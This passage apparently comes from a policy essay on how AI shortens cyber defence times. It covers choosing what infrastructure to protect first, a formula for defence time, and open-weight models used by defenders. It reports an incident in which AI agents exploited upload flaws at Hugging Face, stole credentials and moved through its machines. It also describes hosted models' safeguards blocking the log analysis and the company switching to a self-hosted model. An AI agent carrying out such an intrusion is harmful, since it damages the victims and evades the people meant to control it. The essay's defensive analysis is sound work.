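Ee and Kraprayoon suggest choosing by consequences or by reach. Choosing by consequences means starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and considering how long each would take to recover. They note that a power grid with good fail-safes may be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. Choosing by reach means starting with companies that already protect many others, such as cloud providers and firms that manage security for their customers.

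Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. One repair to the library can eventually protect all of those devices, but each manufacturer has to include it in an update first.

Partial coverage is worth less when attackers can go around it, as they can in DNA screening. But a power station with good defences stays protected even if a distant hospital has none.

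### Which stages AI can shorten

AI has accelerated the search for flaws. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and Cloudflare's team considered Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Repair has sped up at some large companies too. By May, one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

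AI can also draft the repairs. jyn says models write good patches when they get structured instructions, test their own work and review it several times before a person sees it. Drafting is only part of the job, however. If AI makes some stages s times faster, and those stages used to take a months while the others still take b months, the new defence time is

D = a/s + b

Suppose finding a flaw and drafting a fix take 1 month, and approval and deployment take 5. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 6 months to 5.1. Even if the first part took no time, the defence would take 5 months, which only just fits the 5-month window.

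The formula may even be too optimistic, because a faster search gives people at the later stages more to do. Anthropic's reviewers and the maintainers they report to already have more findings than they can handle. AI could reduce this backlog by sorting reports, removing duplicates and testing proposed fixes. It could also help a hospital list its machines, or test an update on a digital twin before installing it. Staff would still have to learn when to trust the tool, and Ee and Kraprayoon warn that regulated organisations cannot do that quickly.

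AI could save less time on vaccines. If it had cut the time for design and regulatory review of the first COVID-19 vaccines to zero, the 326-day process would still have taken about 300 days. AI might help more by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail.

Similar limits apply to the other slow stages. AI can draft a regulation or summarise comments on it, but legislators still have to agree. It can help a utility plan how to replace an old controller, but it cannot install the new one.

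AI therefore shortens defence times most when one organisation controls the whole process, as Mozilla does with Firefox. Toner discusses the more hopeful argument that defenders with the newest closed models could always counter attackers with older ones, and thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. The argument is most convincing for defences that consist mainly of computing, such as detecting an intruder, and least convincing where people have to install or approve something.

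### Defenders' use of open-weight models

When a capable open-weight model is released, some defenders run out of time to adapt, while others can use such a model for the first time. Hugging Face needed one within a month of GLM-5.2's release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by a group of AI agents. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the system that processes uploads. The agents then stole credentials and moved through several groups of the company's machines over a weekend. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face did not know that the agents ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed this five days later.

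Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and reconstructed the attack in hours, work that it says would usually take days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis.

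The investigation took less time. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the company still had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure to recover, because responders could not tell leftover test code from real malware.

In an opinion article for the policy institute CEPA, Brian Williamson uses the case to argue against restrictions in general. He writes that they will at best delay determined hackers and may leave defenders worse off. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson. It said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an emergency.

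The evidence better supports the narrower lesson. The attackers' models in this case were closed models under test, so the incident provides little evidence about what happens when criminals get open weights. Developers can also reduce the problem without removing safeguards for everyone. Anthropic already lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions. Verification in advance would help an investigator whose requests would otherwise be blocked, but sensitive logs would still have to go to an outside provider.

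Hugging Face also had computing power and AI specialists that most victims lack. Smaller models such as GLM-5.3-flash run on equipment that many more organisations can afford. A small hospital would still need people to set up the model, check its conclusions and act on them, and during an attack those same few people would also be trying to keep the hospital running.
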